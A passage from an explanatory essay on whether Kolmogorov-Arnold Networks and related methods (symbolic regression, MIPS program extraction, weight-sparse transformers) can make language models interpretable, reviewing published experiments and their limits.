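Raffel and Chen found that almost all the running time went into the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to adjust each coefficient. In their test, it took 1.03 seconds, compared with about 5 milliseconds for the forward pass. The arithmetic did not cause the slowness, because the running time did not change when they repeated the calculations in the rational functions eight times.

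The cause was the sharing of coefficients. Every input in a group, for every token of every image, contributes to adjusting the same few coefficients, so the processor's threads had to queue to add their contributions to the same places in memory. In this test, each coefficient received about 19 million contributions (1,024 images × 197 tokens × 96 inputs per group).

FlashKAT collects the contributions in faster memory before combining them, which speeds up training by as much as 86.5 times. If the small KAT got the full speedup, it would still take about 1.4 times as long to train as the ViT. The change doesn't make the network easier to read, because it still has the same shared functions and dense weights.

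### Attention and other variants

Researchers have also tried KANs outside the feed-forward block. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Attention*, Maity, Hitsman and colleagues (2025) designed a form of attention for vision transformers that uses Fourier, wavelet, spline or rational functions to learn the interactions between tokens. *Rethinking Vision Architectures with Gated Linear Attention and KAN* (2026) combines a form of attention that needs less compute with KAN functions built from bell-shaped curves. It also describes another recent model, Vision KAN, that replaces attention with such functions.

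*GPT Meets Graphs and KAN Splines* (2025) explores spline layers in the feed-forward blocks of the language model GPT-2 during fine-tuning. *Quantum Variational Activation Functions Empower Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) replaces all the linear layers in GPT-2's transformer blocks with a KAN variant based on functions from quantum computing. This cuts the model to 41 million parameters, about a third of its usual size, but the paper acknowledges that the method is too slow to be practical for very large models.

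These designs aim mainly at accuracy, expressiveness or size. For readability, the most informative experiments are on much smaller language models.

### A language model with every curve on record

*Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, by Felippe Alves and Renato Vicente of the University of São Paulo, examines a transformer with a separate spline on every feed-forward edge. The model has six layers of width 384 and 9.8 million parameters. Alves and Vicente trained it on GuppyLM, a dataset of 57,000 short conversations in the voice of a fish.

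Simplifying the block kept the model's computational demands manageable. An ordinary block of this width has 1,536 hidden nodes, so replacing its layers directly with KAN layers would require 1,179,648 edge functions per block. The simplified block has a single KAN layer with 384 inputs and 384 outputs, which requires 147,456 edge functions, or 884,736 across the whole model. The model also uses a very coarse grid, with two intervals.

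Alves and Vicente reconstructed all 884,736 curves. Only 0.4% were effectively inactive, and 87.8% were clearly nonlinear. For the 50 most active edges in each layer, 300 in all, they fitted six kinds of function: straight lines, parabolas, cubics, two S-shaped curves and x·silu(x). The best fit had an r² above 0.99 for 93.3% of these edges, and it was usually a cubic.

Training accounts for some of this success, since only about 63% of the top edges passed in an untrained network. But the coarse grid accounts for much of it. With two intervals, each edge function is a mixture of just six fixed shapes, five spline bumps and silu, and a cubic can approximate many such mixtures. When Alves and Vicente trained models with finer grids, the share of matched edges collapsed:

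| Grid intervals | Validation loss | Top edges matched |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.288 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.312 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 0.371 | 13.3% |

The coarsest grid, whose curves were easiest to match, also gave the lowest loss. However, an r² of 0.99 is a loose standard, as the pykan tutorial showed, and Alves and Vicente do not report testing the language model with the fitted functions in place of its splines.

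Setting the least active 20–25% of the KAN's edges to zero raised the validation loss by less than 0.005, while removing edges at random did far more damage. However, an ordinary MLP also tolerated the removal of a similar share of its hidden nodes. With 30% removed, validation loss rose by 0.008 for the KAN and 0.011 for the MLP.

### How the language models performed

Alves and Vicente compared several feed-forward designs with MLPs of similar size. One, MLPEdge, keeps a separate function on every edge but represents each function with a tiny MLP instead of a spline. The measures differ between datasets, but lower scores are better in every row of the table. The two larger comparisons used one run per model.

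| Model and data | Parameters | Score | MLP's score | Cost relative to MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spline KAN, GuppyLM | 9.8 million | 0.288 | 0.277 | 1.9 times the training time |
| GR-KAN, GuppyLM | 11.6 million | 0.278 | 0.277 | 1.5 times the training time |
| MLPEdge, WikiText-103 | 125 million | 20.96 | 16.58 | 1.1 times the training time |
| GR-KAN, ClimbMix | 286 million | 0.890 | 0.846 | 1.8 times the time per token |

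Alves and Vicente's most thorough comparison used BabyLM, a standard collection of about ten million words, and BLiMP, a test of whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a similar ungrammatical one. Guessing would score 50%. Over ten random seeds, GR-KAN averaged 63.1% and the ordinary MLP 62.4%. On a supplementary set of sentences, GR-KAN scored 54.0% and the MLP 54.4%. They conclude that neither design has a consistent advantage.

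The models that kept a separate function on every edge did worse. The spline KAN, MLPEdge and a version that also used splines in its attention layers all scored about 59% on a shorter form of BLiMP, while the MLPs and the designs with shared functions scored about 63%. Their smaller size cannot fully explain the gap, because one of the MLPEdge models had about as many parameters as the MLP.

The gap does not prove that single-input functions work poorly for language. The spline KAN's block is a single layer that adds up functions of one input each, so unlike an MLP, which has a hidden layer, it cannot model interactions between inputs within the block. A fairer test would give the KAN a hidden layer too, though this would take much more compute.

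### From curves to a formula

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a formula extracted from the KAN layers of a transformer. Alves and Vicente came closest. They pruned a model and partly matched it to named functions, but they were not trying to identify a formula.

Replacing every learned curve in the model with a symbolic function would produce a very long formula. If cubics replaced the curves in just one block, each of the block's 384 outputs would be a sum of 384 cubics and have 1,153 constants. The next layer's attention would then mix these outputs across tokens before passing them to another block of the same kind.

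The KAT and the GuppyLM model therefore yield no readable formula, for different reasons. The KAT has few curves, but a reader can learn little from them without the millions of weights that mix them. The GuppyLM model has a curve for every connection, the design that made small KANs readable, but that gives it far too many curves to read.

Pruning would have to go much further to change this. Bagrow and Bongard's formula for the strength of concrete had 61 active edges and was already hard to take in as a whole. To match that number, a single GuppyLM block would have to lose 99.96% of its edges. When Alves and Vicente removed just the least active half, the validation loss rose to 0.355. But they pruned the network after training it. A sparsity penalty during training, as in the 2024 procedure, or gates that switch edges off might leave far fewer edges for the same loss. A single block of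 a small model would be a manageable place to test this.

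## What a readable architecture shows about ordinary transformers

Liu and colleagues divide research on the inner workings of neural networks into passive interpretability, which studies networks trained in the standard way, and active interpretability, which designs architectures or training methods that make networks easier to read. They class most of the field's work as passive and KANs as active.

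The language models in daily use are ordinary transformers, and putting KAN layers into transformers has not yet produced a readable one. KANs can therefore help people understand these models only by letting them draw inferences from a readable network to an opaque one. Someone could rewrite the opaque network as a KAN, assume that the opaque network has learned the same formula as a KAN trained on the same task, or train a KAN to imitate it.

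### Rewriting a block as a KAN

Wang and colleagues proved that a KAN can reproduce any ReLU MLP exactly on a bounded domain, and people can read a KAN by plotting its edge functions. It seems to follow that people could read a transformer's feed-forward blocks by converting them into KANs.

Plotting a network's edges helps explain it only when it has few edges and its hidden nodes hold meaningful quantities. Converting a transformer to a KAN doesn't bring about either condition, and a node that summed 768 inputs before the conversion still sums 768 afterwards.

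Superposition survives the conversion too. This is the storage of more features than a network has neurons, so that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. Suppose that two hidden numbers store three features, each of which is either absent (0) or present (1):

h₁ = f₁ − 0.5f₂ − 0.5f₃ and h₂ = 0.87f₂ − 0.87f₃.

As long as the features appear one at a time, later layers can tell them apart, because the pair (h₁, h₂) is (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) or (−0.5, −0.87). But each edge function in the converted network takes only h₁ or only h₂ as input. At h₁ = −0.5 the active feature could be f₂ or f₃, and a plot against h₁ alone can't separate them. A reader would need axes for f₁, f₂ and f₃, which passive researchers were already trying to find. One of their tools is the sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a layer's numbers as a longer list in which most entries are zero.

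The theorem also covers only MLPs. Attention multiplies numbers that come from different tokens, so it would need a separate translation.

The converted network makes the same predictions as the original, so comparing their accuracy cannot tell us whether the conversion made the network easier to understand. Researchers could test this by having people predict how altering one connection would change the model's output, then comparing people who studied the converted block with people who studied the original weights. For a dense block, there is little reason to expect a difference.

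### Inferring a formula from the task

The existence argument starts from the task. If a KAN recovers a short formula from a task's data, the task has a short solution. A transformer that predicts the same data equally well must have learned some solution, and the short formula is an obvious candidate.

This also assumes that ordinary training favours the same solution as KAN training. In a KAN, the sparsity penalty and pruning favour networks that concentrate a computation in a few places. Weight decay, a common penalty in ordinary training, favours spreading the computation out, because it effectively penalizes the square of each weight. Passing a signal through one weight of 1 gives a penalty of 1, while passing it through five weights of 0.2 gives a penalty of only 5 × 0.04 = 0.2.

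The formula can still serve as a hypothesis about the transformer. It implies that certain intermediate quantities should appear inside the network, that some inputs should be harder than others, and that changing an intermediate quantity should change the output in a predictable way. Researchers have checked such predictions on one very simple task, adding hours on a clock.

### The clock and the pizza

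In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Ziming Liu, who went on to develop KANs, was one of the two lead authors, and Tegmark was a co-author. Nanda and colleagues had earlier found that networks solve this task by placing the numbers around a circle and adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1.

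To add angles, a network has to multiply coordinates, as in

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

Attention makes such multiplication possible. Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention they held constant, so it could not multiply this way. Both reached 100% accuracy. The standard network used the clock method, but the constant-attention one averaged the two points instead of adding their angles.

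The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. The midpoint between 0 and 1, which also add up to 1, lies at 15° too, but close to the rim. For 6 and 7 it lies on the opposite side, at 195°. All pairs with the answer 1 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. Finding the right line requires only absolute values, and |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

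The pizza method has a weakness that the clock method lacks. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The closer two inputs come to lying opposite each other, the weaker the signal. For a candidate answer c, the two methods give the scores

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle.

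A network can use several circles with different spacings. Zhong and colleagues isolated the three main circles of the constant-attention network one at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99.2% of the variance in the network's scores, and the clock formula about 75%. A researcher who knew only the clock method might therefore have attributed the remaining quarter to noise.

When Zhong and colleagues left only one circle in place, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8%. It dropped to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the pizza method predicts, while the standard network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Averaging treats both inputs alike, unlike multiplication, so the researchers also measured how similarly small changes to each input's position affected the score, with 100% meaning identical effects. The similarity was 99.4% for the constant-attention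 network and 33.4% for the standard one.

Zhong and colleagues could change which method a network learned by varying its width and the strength of its attention. Stronger attention favoured the clock over the pizza, and wider networks needed stronger attention before the clock became the main method. Many networks used neither in a clean form. Only 34.3% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles by the paper's strict criterion, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which the paper left for later study.

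The existence argument would therefore have failed here for most of the networks, even though the task is simple. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) offers a partial defence of the argument, arguing that the clock and the pizza are low-level variants of a single method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons responds to numbers at a regular interval, and the groups together single out the answer. In a pizza network, for example, one group had an interval of 59/15, or about 3.9, so a neuron that responded strongly to a number also responded strongly to numbers about 4 away. A clock network showed the same kind of pattern.

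If this is right, someone who knew the mathematics of the task could have predicted the general structure of both networks, but not which sums each would get wrong with a single circle left. So a formula from a KAN might be right about a transformer at one level of detail and wrong at another, and anyone who applies it to a transformer has to say which predictions it should support.

A KAN that recovered the inverse-square law from planetary orbits would not even show that a transformer trained on the same orbits had learned that law. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Vafa and colleagues showed that transformers trained on orbits could predict them accurately without having learned Newton's law of gravitation. Formulas fitted to the transformers' predictions implied different force laws for different samples.

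### Imitating a block

The imitation argument requires no assumption about what ordinary training prefers, because the data come from the network itself. A researcher records the inputs and outputs of a feed-forward block on many texts, trains a KAN on these pairs, prunes it, and snaps its learned functions to symbolic ones. The resulting KAN is a surrogate for the block. If its outputs match the block's and its formula is short, the formula would seem to explain how the block works.

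They would know what the block computes, at least on texts like the recorded ones, but not necessarily how, because different steps can produce the same outputs. For example, one program can add the numbers from 1 to 100 one by one, and another can calculate 100 × 101/2. Both return 5,050, but the first program reaches 1,275 after adding the first 50 numbers, a value the second never computes. Even two KANs can compute the same product with different curves.

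A close average match can also hide an important error. Suppose a block has 768 outputs of equal variance, and a surrogate reproduces 767 of them perfectly but replaces the last with its average. The surrogate's overall r² is 0.9987. If closing a bracket depends on that last output, the model will now leave brackets open.

To test a claim about what a block computes, the researcher therefore has to replace the block with the surrogate and measure how well the whole model predicts text. A claim about the steps of that computation also requires changing an intermediate quantity in the surrogate, making the corresponding change in the block, and checking that the two outputs change in the same way.

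### Forces in a graph network

The best early results on extracting formulas from ordinary networks came four years before KANs. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) used graph networks, which treat each particle in a simulation as a node. An MLP computes a message for every pair of particles, the network adds up the messages each particle receives, and another MLP turns the total into an acceleration. Forces in Newtonian physics work the same way, so the researchers asked whether the messages had come to represent forces.

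The standard network had 100 numbers per message. A "bottleneck" version had one number per dimension of the simulated space, and another version kept all 100 but had an L1 penalty on them. The table shows the fraction of variation (R²) in the strongest message components that the true forces explained in two-dimensional simulations.

| Simulated force | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
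| Proportional to 1/r | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Proportional to 1/r² | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

These results are relevant to the choice between passive and active methods. The standard network had the same overall design and data as the others, yet its strongest messages were almost unrelated to the forces. The network must still have carried some information about the forces, since it had to predict accelerations, but the researchers could not read that information off. A constraint during training made the forces visible and did not necessarily reduce accuracy, since the networks with the L1 penalty usually predicted best. The penalty failed on electric charges, though, so sparsity alone does not guarantee a readable result.

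Symbolic regression on the messages then recovered many of the force laws. In a three-dimensional simulation with an inverse-square force, for example, one component came out as

(0.021·Δx·m₂ − 0.077·Δy·m₂)/r³,

where Δx and Δy are the distances between two particles along the axes and m₂ is a mass. Since Δx/r³ is the x-component of an inverse-square force, this is that force seen from a rotated direction.

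A user can also find a formula piece by piece in networks other than KANs. Working on parts of the network shrinks the search, as fitting a KAN edge by edge does.

### When the formula beats the network

Cranmer and colleagues went on to a problem without a known answer. From simulations of the universe, they predicted how much denser than average the surroundings of a clump of dark matter, called a halo, are. The graph network led them to the formula

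δ = C₁ + e/(C₂ + C₃M), with e = Σ_j (C₄ + M_j)/(C₅ + (C₆r_j)^C₇),

where M is the halo's own mass, M_j and r_j are the mass and distance of each neighbour, and the Cs are fitted constants. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand. The researchers describe the form as new.

They then repeated the procedure without the densest 20% of halos, which they kept for testing. The extracted formula had the same form as before.

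| Average error | Graph network | Extracted formula |
|---|---|---|
| Halos used for training | 0.063 | 0.081 |
| Densest halos, held back | 0.142 | 0.089 |

An astronomer should prefer the formula. But it did not repeat the network's mistakes on the densest halos, as it would have if it had described what the network computes. Cranmer and colleagues also refitted the constants to the original data instead of to the network's outputs, which is sensible for science but moves the formula further from the network. They used the network as a step towards a better model, and the formula is poor evidence about how that network handled unfamiliar halos.

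Tan and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the central MLP of a network trained on the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, with formulas. The original network predicted best on the one trajectory used for training, but the formulas did substantially better on average over 200 new trajectories. The researchers suspect that the MLP had learned piecemeal rules that suited its training trajectory, and the formulas evidently left some of those rules out.

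### Formulas inside a language model

SymTorch, the software that Tan and colleagues built for this work, can do the same with almost any part of a network. It records the part's inputs and outputs, passes them to PySR, and replaces the part with the resulting formulas. The rest of the network can then continue training to compensate for errors.

In the most relevant experiment, Tan and colleagues replaced between one and seven MLP layers of a language model. The hybrid models processed text 2% to 19% faster and used up to 18.7% less graphics memory. The experiment also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. No open model of similar size beat the hybrids on either speed or perplexity without doing worse on the other.

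A layer has too many numbers for a formula search, so the method first compresses them with principal component analysis, which replaces many numbers with a few weighted sums of them. At most settings, compression alone raised perplexity nearly as much as compression and formulas together. The researchers conclude that the compression is the main limit and that the formulas do little further damage.

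This is the re-insertion test needed to support a claim about a block's outputs, and the models kept working, though somewhat less well. The result is weaker evidence that the formulas help us understand the block. They describe only what the compression kept, and their variables are unnamed mixtures, so a reader may be able to follow every operation without knowing what a formula represents. The experiment aimed to improve speed, which doesn't require knowing whether the formulas share the block's intermediate steps.

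PySR found these formulas, not a KAN. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published case in which someone trained a KAN on a block of a trained language model, replaced the KAN's learned functions with symbolic ones, and put the resulting formula back into the model.

### Programs from recurrent networks

Some learned procedures contain loops, so no single formula can express them. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that turns small recurrent networks into Python programs. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Ziming Liu and Tegmark were again co-authors.

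MIPS first searches for the smallest network that solves a task perfectly. It then looks at the hidden states, which often fall into tight clusters or onto a regular grid. When the researchers trained a network to add binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states formed four clusters, enough to store two bits. One bit was the next digit of the answer and the other was the carry. The software replaced the clusters with bits and searched for the simplest rules that update them:

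- new digit = 1 if an odd number of the two input bits and the old carry are 1
- new carry = 1 if at least two of them are 1.

This is how people add on paper. To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, the program starts with the rightmost digits. It adds 1 and 1, writes 0 and carries 1. It then adds 1, 0 and the carried 1, and again writes 0 and carries 1. The last carry becomes the first digit of the result, 100, which is 4.

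The program's variables correspond to states of the network, so the program is better evidence of the network's steps than a match between inputs and outputs would be. But its form depends heavily on the choice of coordinates. A network that adds up the last five numbers in a list yielded a program full of updates such as "b − c − d − e + x + 480". After the software simplified the network without changing what it computes, the program just stored the last five numbers and added them. Someone who took the first program literally would have thought the network used a much stranger procedure.

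MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had discarded any task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so the 30 failures were in extraction. In some cases, noise blurred the grid, and a few wrong entries were enough to make the search for a rule fail. In others, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, the network stored information in continuous quantities that the method could not turn into integers.

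These networks were also atypical. Searching for the smallest network that works favors simple solutions, and 16 of the tasks needed only a single hidden number. Michaud and colleagues left to future work both transformers and tasks that need much larger networks.

### Transformers with few connections

The most direct attempt to build a readable transformer does not use a KAN. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers with almost all weights set to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and zeroed the rest, leaving about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. The nonlinearities are fixed, as in any MLP, so these models are easier to read because they have few connections.

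The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do the task with everything else switched off, meaning fixed at its average value. Among models that predicted code equally well, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense ones. Switching off only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model needed it.

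One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 9 connections. An early MLP produces one signal that is positive for any quotation mark, and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark.

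Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an open-bracket signal over all the preceding text and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. Gao and colleagues recognized that this method must fail on long lists, because the average shrinks as the text grows. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 tokens give 0.02. The complete sparse model did make mistakes when closing long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

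This is the best evidence that we can learn about ordinary transformers from readable ones. The researchers read a mechanism in a sparse model, used it to predict a surprising error, and found the same error in dense models. Although the prediction could easily have been wrong, its success does not prove that the dense models count brackets in the same way, since other methods that average over the text could fail similarly.

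Gao and colleagues also tried to connect the two kinds of model directly. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", placed before every attention step and every MLP, that translate between its internal numbers and those of an existing dense model. The training favoured translations that let a calculation start in one model and continue in the other with little change in the prediction. This is a stricter form of imitation than matching a block's outputs, because the two models must correspond at many points in the calculation.

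They then ran two intervention tests. In the first, they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type from double to single, translated that change through a bridge, and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of producing a single quotation mark rose steeply. In the second, they changed a signal that distinguishes lines such as "while True", which end in a colon, from lines such as "return True", which do not. The dense model shifted towards producing the colon, but less strongly.

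Both results suggest that the dense model contains something corresponding to the sparse model's signal. They don't show how the dense model computes it, and it may use thousands of connections where the sparse model uses a handful. The researchers also chose the signals by hand and had trained the sparse model to correspond to the dense one, and they call the results preliminary.

Later work suggests that researchers cannot read dense models weight by weight, whatever those models have in common with sparse ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks for explanations of single weights in a sparse model trained on code, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had such an explanation, but this was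 not true of the dense models.

The other obstacle is the computation and researchers' time required. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and they do not expect sparse models ever to match the leading models. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took about a day of a researcher's time. They suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 to learn which mechanisms to look for elsewhere, or bridging a sparse model to a leading one only on a narrow set of texts, such as those involving deception or refusals.

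### Replacing the network instead of explaining it

Tegmark and others draw the more radical conclusion that if people can extract a readable program from a network, they can use the program and discard the network. Michaud and colleagues describe their ultimate goal as provably safe AI systems and cite a 2023 paper by Tegmark and Omohundro, whose subtitle calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

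The proposal removes the hardest requirement on an explanation, which is that it be faithful to the network's steps. An unfaithful explanation will mislead people about what the network does next. A replacement only has to perform the same task well, so a program can add numbers differently from the network as long as it adds them correctly. The dark-matter formula was a good replacement for its network, even though it was a poor guide to what the network did on unfamiliar halos.

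An extracted program can also be proved correct. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to show that their program correctly adds any two binary numbers, including numbers far longer than those in the tests. Testing the network could not establish this. The program is also exact, whereas a network's internal numbers only approximate the right values.

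The main objection is that nobody has such a replacement for broad language tasks. MIPS handled about half of a list of short exercises on bits and integers. The hybrid language models of Tan and colleagues kept their attention layers and most of their other parts, and they lost some accuracy with each added layer of formulas. KANs can't simply serve as a readable substitute either, since *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* found no consistent advantage for them and produced no formula. Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that capable models do complex things in ways that have no simple description, in which case an extracted program would be as hard to read as the network.

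Even with better extraction, a proof would need a specification for the program to meet. For addition, the specification takes one line, but nobody can write down what counts as a correct answer to an arbitrary question. Proving narrower properties, such as that the program never sends a password to an outside address, is more realistic, but someone still has to define what counts as sending it.

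An alternative to extraction is to have a language model write a program from examples of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of early 2024, wrote correct programs for 30 of the same 62 tasks, and today's models would presumably do better. People can check such a program without understanding the model that wrote it, so the case for extraction is strongest where a network has learned a procedure that no person or language model can write down. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, though people already knew how to do all 13.

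Defenders of replacement can make the more modest proposal of using verified programs only for narrow parts of a system's work, such as arithmetic or access control. This is feasible now, but the language model would still decide when to call those programs and how to use the results, and those decisions would remain as opaque as before.
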